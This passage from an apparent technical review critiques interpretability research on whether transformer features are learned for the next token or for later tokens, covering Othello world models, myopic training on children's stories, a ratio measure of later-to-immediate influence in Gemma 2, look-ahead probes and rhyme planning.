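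where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the probe predicts, the floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. In Othello the ceiling is 1. A probe score of 0.6 is then 60% of the available range if the simple inputs predict nothing, but only 20% if they already reach 0.5. The colors of useful and useless discs may not be equally easy to guess from, say, which player first played on the square. If they aren't, part of the difference between the probe scores comes from the game and not from the model.

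### Boards that share their legal moves

These results bear on a disagreement about whether Othello models learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout. A test that matches the models' internal features to the board without labeled examples reached up to 99% accuracy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion by examining what trained models learn from further training. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labeled examples, and recorded how it labeled other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the model generalizes from the board, it should treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same board and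 separately when they don't.

The transformer tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 means the model fully separates different boards, it scored 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same ones. In a related test, Vafa and colleagues trained a model of another design, Mamba, to output the whole board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

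Integrated influence offers an explanation for why the model lumps together boards with the same legal moves. The direct part of the gradient favors squares that affect the next move, so the model represents the other squares more weakly, and those are often the squares that distinguish such boards. Rofin and colleagues claim to have shown that the direct part causes the lumping. That seems too strong, because they studied how features formed in their own, smaller model and did not repeat the labeling test on it.

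Their other claim, that the model also learns the useless squares, gets some support from Vafa and colleagues' own data. One of the tasks in that study was to say which color had more discs on the board, which depends on every disc, whether or not it affects the next move. A transformer that had learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy after further training on this task, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Some of that advantage may come from a generally better starting point, but it would be hard to explain if the model had kept only information about which moves are legal.

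*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how little next-token accuracy may reveal about information that matters later. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the grid, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The number of discs in a column doesn't help predict legal moves until the column is full, when it rules that column out.

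They therefore compare whole continuations instead of single tokens. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations. Two that lead to different positions should differ in at least one continuation, even if the difference only appears many moves later. Transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides predicted a possible turn nearly 100% of the time but did badly on these tests, and their route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

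### Syntax and position in children's stories

Nobody can list all the useful features of ordinary language in advance, but researchers can compare features that plausibly differ in usefulness. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token passages cut from random points in the stories of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 generated. They looked in the models for the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical roles, such as the subject of a verb, and how far into the original story a token stood. Because a passage can start anywhere in a story, the model can only infer this last feature from the content.

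Probes recovered the syntactic features about equally well from myopic and ordinary models. In all four layers, the direct part of the gradient contributed more to these features than the pre-cached part did. For position in the story, the pre-cached part contributed more in the two middle layers, and its contribution appeared only partway through training. This fits the idea that a word's part of speech helps predict the next word, while knowing that a story is near its end helps predict words over a longer stretch. These results also make it more likely, though far from certain, that the plural feature on "dogs" was learned because it helps predict verbs that come right after their nouns.

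The loss, however, averaged 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones, a gap of 0.76, more than six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2. Syntax can't explain this gap, since the myopic models had it too, and position in the story seems too narrow to explain much of it. The experiment therefore suggests that pre-caching isn't needed for syntax, but what it is needed for remains less clear.

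Model size does not easily explain the difference between the two gaps. Excluding the vocabulary tables, the TinyStories models have about 0.8 million parameters and GPT-2 about 85 million, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments the gap grew with size. But that trend may not extend down to models this small, because a model with four layers has fewer steps than one with twelve in which to redo work that an earlier position could have prepared. The text may matter more. Children's stories often repeat the same names and objects, and copying what followed a word the last time it appeared takes two attention layers, with the first preparing information for the second. The TinyStories models were also trained on less text, about 65 million tokens with four passes over the same passages, while GPT-2 was trained on about 290 million tokens in a single pass. Longer training might have narrowed the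 gap, although the two loss curves were apart from very early on.

The two groups also seem to have blocked the gradient at different places. Attention converts the vector at each earlier position into a key, which helps determine how much weight that position gets, and a value, which is the information a later position receives. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before this conversion, so the losses at later positions still train the weights that perform it. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the conversion. Those weights would then learn only from each position's attention to itself, which might make the model worse at retrieving any kind of earlier information. If so, part of the 0.76 is due to poorly trained attention rather than the absence of pre-caching. Training the same model on the same stories with each way of blocking the gradient would settle this.

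### Predictions made before training

In 2026 one researcher tested a much stricter rule, under which a model represents a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. Before training the models, the researcher published two sets of predictions in a code repository so that nobody could change them afterwards.

The first set concerned paths through 8×8 mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the starting cell should have disappeared from the activations late in a path. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.15. The rule also failed in the other direction, because the model did not represent distance in the maze, a feature the researcher had expected it to need.

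The researcher then relaxed the rule: attention might carry information from the input forward whether or not it is useful, but a quantity that the model has to compute should still be absent if the next token doesn't require it. The researcher tested this on logs of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. As predicted, the size of the first response in a session was still present later. A running count of large responses should have been absent, but the probe's advantage over an untrained model was 0.29, and 0.22 after correcting for the token's position in the session.

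The models were very small, and the web logs are a weaker test than the mazes, since a count of large responses may well help to predict what a real visitor does next. Still, one would expect these failures if pre-caching and circuit sharing also produce features, because the strict rule allows only for the direct part of the gradient.

A probe can therefore find a feature that has no use at its own position, but probing alone doesn't show whether the feature is useful later. Ablation should separate some of these cases. In the version of Conditioned Majority with separate weights, removing the "A" marks from the random half ought to ruin the answers that follow. Removing the running count at the fifth token of the Majority task would probably change very little, even though a probe can read it there. For an Othello disc with no bearing on the next move, the result would depend on whether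 the disc matters later in the game.

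## The ratio of later to immediate influence

Training a model twice to trace its features is practical for a network with a million parameters but far too expensive for a large language model. Rofin and colleagues therefore studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, only after it had been trained. They ablated its features one at a time and computed each feature's Q ratio, which is its later-token influence divided by its immediate influence. In the invented example of the plural feature on "dogs", the immediate influence is 0.05 and the later-token influence is 0.262, so Q is about 5.2.

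They interpret a high Q as a sign that a feature is pre-cached, and a low Q as a sign that training produced it for the current prediction. But an ablation shows only what a feature does in the finished model, so this interpretation needs an argument that connects Q to training.

### Computing Q on Gemma 2

The features come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The SAE in this experiment reads the residual stream at layer 15 and has 16,384 features. For each feature, the procedure is as follows:

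1. Collect texts in which the feature is highly active from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, and drop texts that are too similar to one another.
2. In each text, find the token where the feature is strongest, and keep the ten tokens after it.
3. Run the model on the text. Then run it again, but pass the vector at the chosen token through the SAE, set the feature's strength to zero, and put the decoded vector back into the model.
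4. Compute the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions for each of the ten following tokens, and divide the sum of the later divergences by the immediate one.
5. Average this ratio over the texts.

Steps 2 and 3 both affect the result. The strongest position may not be typical of the feature, and the decoded vector includes the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the ablation.

Of the predictions for the ten following tokens, one is immediate and nine are later, so Q would be 9 if an ablation changed all ten equally. The distribution of Q peaks between 0.1 and 1.1, so ablating a typical feature changes the next prediction at least eight times as much as it changes the average later one.

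In the last step, Rofin and colleagues drop any feature whose KL divergences, summed over the following tokens and averaged over the texts, come to less than 0.05. This removes 1,819 features and leaves 14,565. As printed, the formula for this filter starts its sum one token late and leaves out the immediate prediction. That is probably a slip in the notation, and it is much more plausible that the filter includes both immediate and later divergences, because the lowest Q in the results is 0.002. If every remaining feature had an average later-token influence of at least 0.05, a Q that low would require an immediate divergence of 20 or more in at least one text. The ablation would have had to make the tokens the model expected hundreds of millions of times less likely.

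### From gradients to ablations

Suppose someone deleted a feature from the finished model and then resumed training. The loss on the next token and the losses on later tokens would both put pressure on the model to restore the feature. Rofin and colleagues argue that Q approximates the ratio of the pressure from later tokens to the pressure from the next token.

They start from the influence measure that they used on small models, the inner product of the gradient of the feature mismatch $R$ with one part of the loss gradient, here the direct or the pre-cached part. Let $w$ be the feature's direction, $r$ the residual stream vector at the chosen layer and position, and $J$ the matrix of the derivatives of $r$, with a row for each number in $r$ and a column for each parameter of the model. If $\Delta$ is the change in the feature's strength, then

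$$\nabla_\theta R = \Delta\, J^{\top} w$$

because the mismatch depends on the parameters only through $r$. The direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient also pass through $r$ by definition, so each has the form

$$\nabla_\theta L_c = J^{\top} g_c$$

where $c$ stands for "direct" or "pre-cached" and $g_c$ is the gradient of the corresponding loss with respect to $r$. The influence is then

$$I_c = \Delta\, w^{\top} J J^{\top} g_c$$

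The proof next moves the two $J$ factors outside the product, as if they were a single number, and they cancel when one influence is divided by the other. This leaves the ratio of $w^{\top} g_{\text{pre-cached}}$ to $w^{\top} g_{\text{direct}}$. To a first approximation, $\Delta\, w^{\top} g_c$ is how much the ablation raises the loss. If the model's predictions match the true distribution of text exactly, the expected increase in loss at each position equals the KL divergence at that position. Substituting the divergences for these increases gives Q.

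Moving the $J$ factors outside the product isn't valid in general, because $JJ^{\top}$ is a matrix. It can be moved out for every possible $g_c$ only if $w$ is one of its eigenvectors, meaning that $JJ^{\top}w = \lambda w$ for some number $\lambda$, which then cancels. Otherwise the influence also depends on parts of $g_c$ that are orthogonal to $w$. Neither this check nor the later one on the first-order step is in Rofin and colleagues' paper.

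An example with only two numbers in $r$ shows how much this can matter. Let

$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad JJ^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_{\text{direct}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the pre-cached gradient is $(1, 4)$, the simplified ratio is 1, because it uses only the first number of each gradient. The actual influences are 6 and 2, so their ratio is 3. If the pre-cached gradient is $(1, -4)$, the simplified ratio is still 1, but the actual ratio is −1, so the later losses would push against the feature. The simplified and actual ratios differ because of the off-diagonal entries of $JJ^{\top}$, which are nonzero when the same weights affect both numbers in $r$, so that a training step that changes one also changes the other.

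The problem disappears in one theoretical case. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) describes the equivalent matrix for a network's outputs, the empirical neural tangent kernel. In an infinitely wide network whose weights are scaled in a particular way, this matrix becomes proportional to the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector. Real networks can be far from this limit. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) found that two well-known image classifiers behaved quite differently from the theory's predictions, although wider versions came closer. We can't infer from image classifiers how large the error is in Gemma's residual stream, but the infinite-width result isn't a safe reason to ignore it.

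The approximation also seems avoidable. The influence is $\Delta$ times the inner product of two gradients, $J^{\top}w$ and $J^{\top}g_c$, and backpropagation can compute both in a trained model. That would take a few backward passes per text and no retraining. For a model trained with Adam, the calculation would also have to include the optimizer's separate rescaling for each weight.

### The first-order step and the perfect model

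For small ablations, the proof's first-order step doubles both the immediate and the later terms, so the error cancels in their ratio. The step uses the slope of the KL divergence at the ablated model. The slope at the intact model is zero, because the divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and can't be negative, so a first-order estimate from that point would predict no effect. If an ablation moves the activations a small distance $t$ along the feature's direction, the divergence at a given position is about $\tfrac{1}{2}ht^2$, where $h$ measures how sensitive that prediction is. The slope at the ablated model is then $ht$, and multiplying it by the distance gives $ht^2$, twice the true divergence.

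This works only while the divergence grows with the square of the distance, and removing a feature where it is strongest may be too large a change for that to hold. If, at that distance, the immediate divergence grew only in proportion to $t$ while the later ones still grew with $t^2$, the estimate would be correct for the immediate influence but twice the later influence. The ratio computed from the gradients would then be twice Q.

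The assumption of a perfect model matters because an ablation can improve an imperfect model's predictions. This lowers the loss, but the KL divergence is still positive. For example, at "woman", the plural feature on "dogs" interferes with predicting the correct verb, "sees". Suppose the intact model gives "sees" a probability of 0.7 and "see" 0.3, and the ablation changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss on "sees" falls by 0.25, so training on that token would weaken the feature. But the KL divergence is 0.15, which raises Q.

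For this reason Q can't be negative, even when the influences it approximates are. A feature that helps the next prediction but mostly interferes with later ones could have a high Q, so a high Q doesn't show that training produced a feature for later use.

The argument also applies only near the finished model, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. They don't claim that Q describes the whole course of training. This restriction matters in their own experiment on children's stories, where the pre-cached contribution to the feature for position in the story appeared only partway through training. A feature could likewise develop because it helps predict the next token, and later acquire most of its uses at distant positions. Its Q would then be high at the end of training even though pre-caching had little to do with its origin.

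Q leaves out circuit sharing. Its numerator corresponds to the pre-cached part of the gradient and its denominator to the direct part, and neither includes losses that shape the feature without passing through the chosen vector. Ablating the feature at that position doesn't change these losses, so it can't reveal their contribution. In the Othello model, the shared part contributed more than the other two parts to the features for squares that did not affect the next move. A low Q therefore indicates only that the direct pressure was probably larger than the pre-cached pressure near the end of training, not that most of the feature came from direct learning.

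One could test how much these approximations matter in practice by computing Q in the small models, where the integrated influence of each part is already available, and checking whether the two methods rank the features in the same order. Rofin and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### Large ratios from small effects

Even if Q described training perfectly, it would not measure how much a feature matters for later predictions. Take two invented features:

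| Feature | Immediate influence | Later-token influence | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.06 | 6,000 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Feature A's Q is 12,000 times as high as feature B's, but ablating feature B changes later predictions about 17 times as much as ablating feature A does. Feature A would rank near the top for Gemma even though it barely passes the 0.05 filter. The filter doesn't solve the problem because it sets a minimum for the whole effect, not for the denominator.

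Averaging the ratios over texts makes small denominators matter even more. Suppose a feature has an immediate influence of 0.0001 and a later-token influence of 0.2 in one text, and 0.5 and 0.2 in another. The ratios are 2,000 and 0.4, and their average is about 1,000. The later influence is the same in both texts, so the average is this large almost entirely because the first denominator is close to zero. Adding up the influences before dividing gives 0.4/0.5001, or about 0.8. The feature looks overwhelmingly pre-cached if we average the ratios, but slightly more direct than pre-cached if we add first.

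Researchers have had the same problem when scoring circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out a task. A common score divides the behavior of the circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, by the behavior of the whole model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The circuit's discoverers had averaged each behavior over all the sentences before dividing. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each sentence and averaged the percentages, the score was substantially higher. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

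To find out where such extreme scores come from, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured how far each sentence's ratio was from its ideal value of 1. In one set of sentences about verb agreement, most errors were small, but one was 20. The largest errors tended to occur where the denominator, which measures the whole model's behavior, was close to zero. Before division, the gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller for those sentences than for others. They conclude that the extreme values are "merely a consequence of normalization" and recommend that an overall score give less weight to examples with a small denominator.

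For Q, adding up the influences before dividing has that effect. If $I_s$ is the immediate influence in text $s$ and $Q_s$ is the ratio there, then

$$\frac{\sum_s \text{later}_s}{\sum_s I_s} = \frac{\sum_s I_s Q_s}{\sum_s I_s}$$

so the result is an average of the ratios in which each text counts in proportion to its immediate influence. It has the opposite weakness, since one text with a very large immediate influence can hide what happens in the others. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios is a compromise, and for the two texts above it gives about 28. None of the three answers is wrong as arithmetic, but a feature whose classification depends on the choice between them should not count as clearly pre-cached or clearly direct.

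Very small divergences are also vulnerable to rounding. When two predictions are nearly identical, rounding errors may make up much of the divergence between them, and Q divides by that number. Rounding can instead make the KL divergence infinite, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher found in a small Pythia model when computers sometimes rounded a token's probability to exactly zero.

### The features at the extremes

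Q ranges from 0.002 to 13,710.8 across the 14,565 features. The table shows some of the highest and lowest values and two from the middle. The descriptions are shortened from those a language model wrote for Neuronpedia.

| Q | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.006 | French pronouns and verb forms |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
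| 0.013 | Compiler directives in code |
| 0.125 | Standards and standardization |
| 0.663 | Poverty and marginalized communities |
| 756.9 | Colons and other punctuation marks |
| 1,853.5 | Software licenses and usage rights |
| 6,946.1 | Web development, especially libraries |
| 13,710.8 | Class and method definitions in programs |

Some of these ratios are easy to understand. After "An", the next word has to begin with a vowel sound, and the restriction no longer matters once that word has appeared. A class definition affects a program for many lines. But code features appear at both the high and low ends, so explaining why they affect later tokens accounts only for the high ratios.

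Rofin and colleagues noticed that code was concentrated in both tails, then tested this pattern on all the features. They gave each feature's description to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and asked whether the property concerned code, programming languages or math, and whether it concerned syntax or text structure. A feature counted as formal if either answer was yes. They then fitted a log-normal distribution to Q in each group. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of Q was 1.63 ± 0.03 for formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the rest, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 5.1 in Q for formal features and 3.4 for the others.

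This is a clear difference in spread, but it is harder to interpret for code in particular, because "syntax or text structure" covers many features of ordinary language, and one model assigned the labels based on another model's descriptions.

The log-normal curve also fits the top of the distribution badly. Even with a center of 1.1, the upper end of the typical range, and the wider spread of 1.63, the highest Q is 5.8 standard deviations above the center, and the ten highest values are all at least four above it. In a sample of 14,565 from a log-normal distribution, one would expect at most one value that is at least four standard deviations above the center. The lowest Q is less than four standard deviations below the same center and needs no special explanation. Near-zero denominators would produce this kind of long upper tail, but a small group of unusual features could too. Publishing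 the numerator and denominator for the top features would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering towards code

The labels come from descriptions of the texts in which a feature is active. Rofin and colleagues also checked them by steering, which means making a feature artificially strong and looking at the text the model writes. They added ten times the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token and had the model write 64 passages of 20 tokens each, without a prompt. They then counted the punctuation marks and had another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge whether each passage was code.

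Steering with high-Q features led to more code and punctuation than average, but steering with low-Q features did not. Both the descriptions and the steering results therefore connect high-Q features with formal text, while only the descriptions connect low-Q features with it. Perhaps a low-Q code feature mostly promotes one particular next symbol, so adding it everywhere doesn't make the model write a program. The steering strength, ten times the direction, may also suit some features better than others.

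They also compared the spread of Q between features that produced more than the median amount of code or punctuation and features that produced less:

| Measured in the steered text | Spread, above the median | Spread, below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.479 | 1.428 |
| Punctuation | 1.519 | 1.351 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the gap for code is only 0.05, compared with 0.40 when the groups came from the descriptions. Steering therefore gives fairly weak support for the link between extreme values and code. Even a strong result would only confirm what the features are about. It wouldn't show that Q had correctly identified which of them training produced for later use.

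### Predictable tokens and small denominators

Rofin and colleagues suggest that code requires pre-caching because a model has to track formal structure, such as which brackets and blocks are open. This is a reasonable explanation for the high values. The values may also be high because code contains many tokens that are almost certain in advance, which make the denominator small whatever the feature is.

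The same change inside the model has much less effect on a prediction that is nearly certain. Suppose two tokens could come next, the model gives one of them probability $p$, and an ablation changes the logarithm of the odds between them by a small amount $\delta$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. If an ablation doubles the odds of the other token, the divergence is about 0.059 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0003 when $p$ is 0.999, nearly 200 times less. An ablation that pushed equally hard on every prediction would have a very high Q at a position where the next token was certain and the following ones were open.

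Conversely, if the next token is hard to guess, such as a name a programmer has just invented, and the nine after it are routine, the later divergences will be small and Q will be low. Text that alternates between routine and unpredictable tokens could therefore produce both very high and very low values of Q. This would explain why code appears in both tails, which the need to track formal structure does not explain by itself.

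Several studies show that code is predictable. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java has 3 to 4 bits less entropy per token than English under older models that use only the last few words. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a recent coding model wrote short programs for graphics processors and similar hardware with an average entropy of around 0.1 per token. That is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens when one has a probability of 0.98 or 0.99. But the model wrote this code itself, so the code was probably more predictable to it than code written by people would be. Neither result describes the texts used for Q.

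English text also contains tokens that a model can predict almost perfectly. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that their share grows as the model reads more of a text. If these tokens are as common in the ordinary-language texts from Neuronpedia as in the code, predictability can't explain the difference between the two groups of features.

Comparing programming languages could test this idea. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict code from 881 GitHub projects. Java was among the most predictable languages and the command-line language Shell among the least, and the ranking was largely the same on different collections of code. If near-certain tokens cause the extreme values, features for Java should have extreme values more often than features for Shell.

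A more direct test would be to ablate other active features at the same position. If they all have a high Q, then Q mostly describes the position, not the feature. If only one does, the predictability of the next token doesn't explain its high Q, since that predictability is the same for all of them.

A small denominator of this kind is not necessarily a mistake. When the next token is certain, its loss puts little pressure on any feature, so the pressure to restore a deleted feature would come mostly from later tokens. Q would be accurate for that position. But the same feature might be active in thousands of other places where it helps to predict an uncertain next token, so it would be wrong to call the feature as a whole pre-cached based on the few texts in which it was strongest.

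### What Q is meant to show

Rofin and colleagues claim only that Q indicates whether a feature is more likely to be direct or pre-cached in the region around the finished model. They use it to look for patterns across thousands of features, and to test whether pre-cached features are also the ones that make later tokens readable from the activations. Errors in individual Q values matter less for these purposes, unless they affect one kind of text more than another, which might happen with predictable code.

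The paper doesn't present Q as a measure of importance, but some of its wording could suggest that it is one. The abstract describes the features in the two tails as having "extremely high or low influence on future tokens", but Q measures that influence only relative to the influence on the next token. The invented feature A would fit the description "extremely high" even though its later-token influence is 0.06, while feature B, whose later-token influence is 1, would not. The paper also calls Q the "pre-caching degree", which sounds like a fact about how the feature developed, although it says elsewhere that Q doesn't cover the whole training path.

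## Carrying information about future tokens and influencing them

Rofin and colleagues also used Q to study look-ahead, the fact that a model's current activations contain some information about tokens several steps ahead. The features that carry this information can differ from the ones that influence those tokens. A researcher may be able to read a future word from activations that the model never uses to produce it, and a feature may be essential for a later prediction without being enough, on its own, to show what that prediction will be.

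### Reading several tokens from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much information the internal vectors of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, carry about tokens beyond the next one. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the vector at "in" into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model produced "New York City" there too. This worked best when the unrelated prompt was ten artificial tokens trained for this purpose. At the best layer, the model's choice for the token after next matched the original in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20% for a baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow each other. The best layer was in the middle of the network, whereas information about the next token was clearest in the last layer.

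These figures probably overstate how much one vector contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. The run with the copied vector also received the original tokens between that vector and the token to be predicted, so "New" was already in its input when it had to produce "York". Linear maps, which received only the vector, were right about a quarter of the time at the same layer. Accuracy with the trained prompt also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was lowest to 95% where it was highest.

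So look-ahead may partly reflect how predictable a text is. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give an extreme case. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could read many future tokens from its activations, even though writing the sequence takes no planning.

### Distinctions that don't affect the next token

Activations can also contain information that matters only later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the current state, but can give each state a probability. This list of probabilities is the belief state. If $\eta$ is the belief state and $T^{(x)}$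 holds the probability of producing token $x$ while moving between each pair of states, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of these processes repeatedly generates two random bits, followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the cycle starts learns nothing about the second bit from the first, and so makes the same next-token prediction whether the first bit is 0 or 1. The observer's belief state still differs between the two cases, because the third token depends on both bits.

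The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations to the belief states, then compared the distances between pairs of states in the activations with the distances between the true belief states. The two matched closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Differences in next-token predictions accounted for much less, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The match appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers.

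Their explanation is that a model that discards a distinction now may be unable to predict correctly when the distinction matters later. For a recurrent network, which has to carry all its information about earlier tokens forward in a single state, this is a mathematical result about optimal prediction. A transformer can instead use attention to retrieve the two random bits when it predicts the third token. For transformers, Shai and colleagues therefore present the idea as a hypothesis that their results support. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They point out that they showed only that the trained model represents the belief states. They did not test whether it uses them to update its beliefs.

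### The look-ahead test on Gemma

Wu and colleagues proposed pre-caching and breadcrumbs as rival explanations of look-ahead. If pre-caching is correct, features with a high Q should be the ones that make later tokens readable from the residual stream. Rofin and colleagues tested this on the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. For each distance of up to five tokens, they trained a separate matrix $W$ that converts the residual stream vector at one position into a vector from which Gemma's own output layer predicts the token that far ahead.

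The next step is to find out which features $W$ relies on. A standard decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, ranks the directions in the input by how strongly $W$ responds to them. Let $V_r$ contain the top $r$ directions, and let $e$ be the direction the SAE uses to detect a feature. The feature's alignment with the look-ahead map is the cosine of the angle between $e$ and the space those directions span:

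$$a = \frac{\lVert V_r^{\top} e \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

The alignment is 1 if the feature lies within that space and 0 if it is orthogonal to the space. For example, if the stream had only three numbers and $W$ responded most strongly to the first two, a feature with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) would have an alignment of 0.6.

Across features, the rank correlation between alignment and Q was negative at every distance. Features classified as pre-cached by Q therefore contributed less to look-ahead than direct ones. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since it suggests that later tokens are readable mainly because they depend on features that are also needed for the current prediction.

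But Q has the immediate influence in its denominator, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. Taking logarithms doesn't change a rank correlation, and it turns the ratio into a difference. For covariance, which is easier to split up than rank correlation, this gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, \ln Q) = \mathrm{cov}(a, \ln \text{later}) - \mathrm{cov}(a, \ln \text{immediate})$$

The result is negative whenever alignment goes together with immediate influence more strongly than with later-token influence, even if it goes together with both. Four invented features show how far this can go:

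| Feature | Alignment | Immediate influence | Later-token influence | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Alignment has a rank correlation of −1 with Q and +1 with later-token influence. A similar pattern could easily occur in Gemma, because the look-ahead map predicts through the same output layer as the model, and neighboring tokens often relate to the same topic. A feature that makes "judge" more likely now is often a good sign that "court" will appear three tokens later.

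Correlating alignment with later-token influence alone would show which situation holds. A positive correlation, as in the table, would still fit breadcrumbs, because under breadcrumbs the features that matter most later also matter most now. If the correlation were zero or negative, the look-ahead map would rely largely on features that the model uses little for later predictions. Look-ahead would then be weak evidence of how the model produces those tokens. Rofin and colleagues report the correlation only for Q, but they measured both influences for every feature, so computing this one would need no new ablations.

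The random bits show a separate weakness. Before the second bit appears, the third token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so a look-ahead map would leave out the first bit. If a model prepared this bit at its own position for later use, ablating it there would leave the next prediction unchanged but ruin the prediction of the third token. Q would be very large and the alignment zero, which is the pattern that Rofin and colleagues take as evidence against pre-caching as the source of look-ahead. Pre-caching would not be the source of look-ahead here, but the task would still depend on it. Features for class definitions in code may work in a similar way, since their effect on a token five steps ahead depends on what the programmer writes in between.

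There are also two smaller mismatches. $W$ was learned from ordinary text, where a feature for web development is rarely active, while Q comes from the texts in which each feature is strongest. The alignment uses the direction that detects a feature, but an ablation removes the direction that the SAE's decoder writes, and the two can differ.

So the correlation makes it unlikely that pre-cached features, as Q defines them, are the main source of linear look-ahead in Gemma. It is much weaker evidence about how much the model pre-caches, and it doesn't show that features with a high Q are unimportant.

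### A rhyme chosen in advance

The first line of a rhyming couplet restricts the last word of the second, so researchers can test at a single position whether features carry information about that word and whether they influence it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described an example in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the two lines. Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

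The same features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them led the model to write a different sentence. A change at the newline can affect the final word through attention or by changing the earlier words of the line. In a fixed passage the earlier words can't change, so later-token influence includes only the effect through attention.

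Hanna and Ameisen tried to separate the two routes in the Qwen-3 models. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of another couplet. With this steering, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from the steered lines and had the models complete them without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words in between did not require the new one. In these models, the rhyme seems to depend mostly on information that attention carries from the first line.

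### Two studies of where the rhyme is stored

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each, 85 to build the intervention and 20 to test it. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added a single vector at one layer and one token:

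$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the average activation at that layer and token over the lines with that rhyme. They applied it either to the last word of the first line or to the newline after it.

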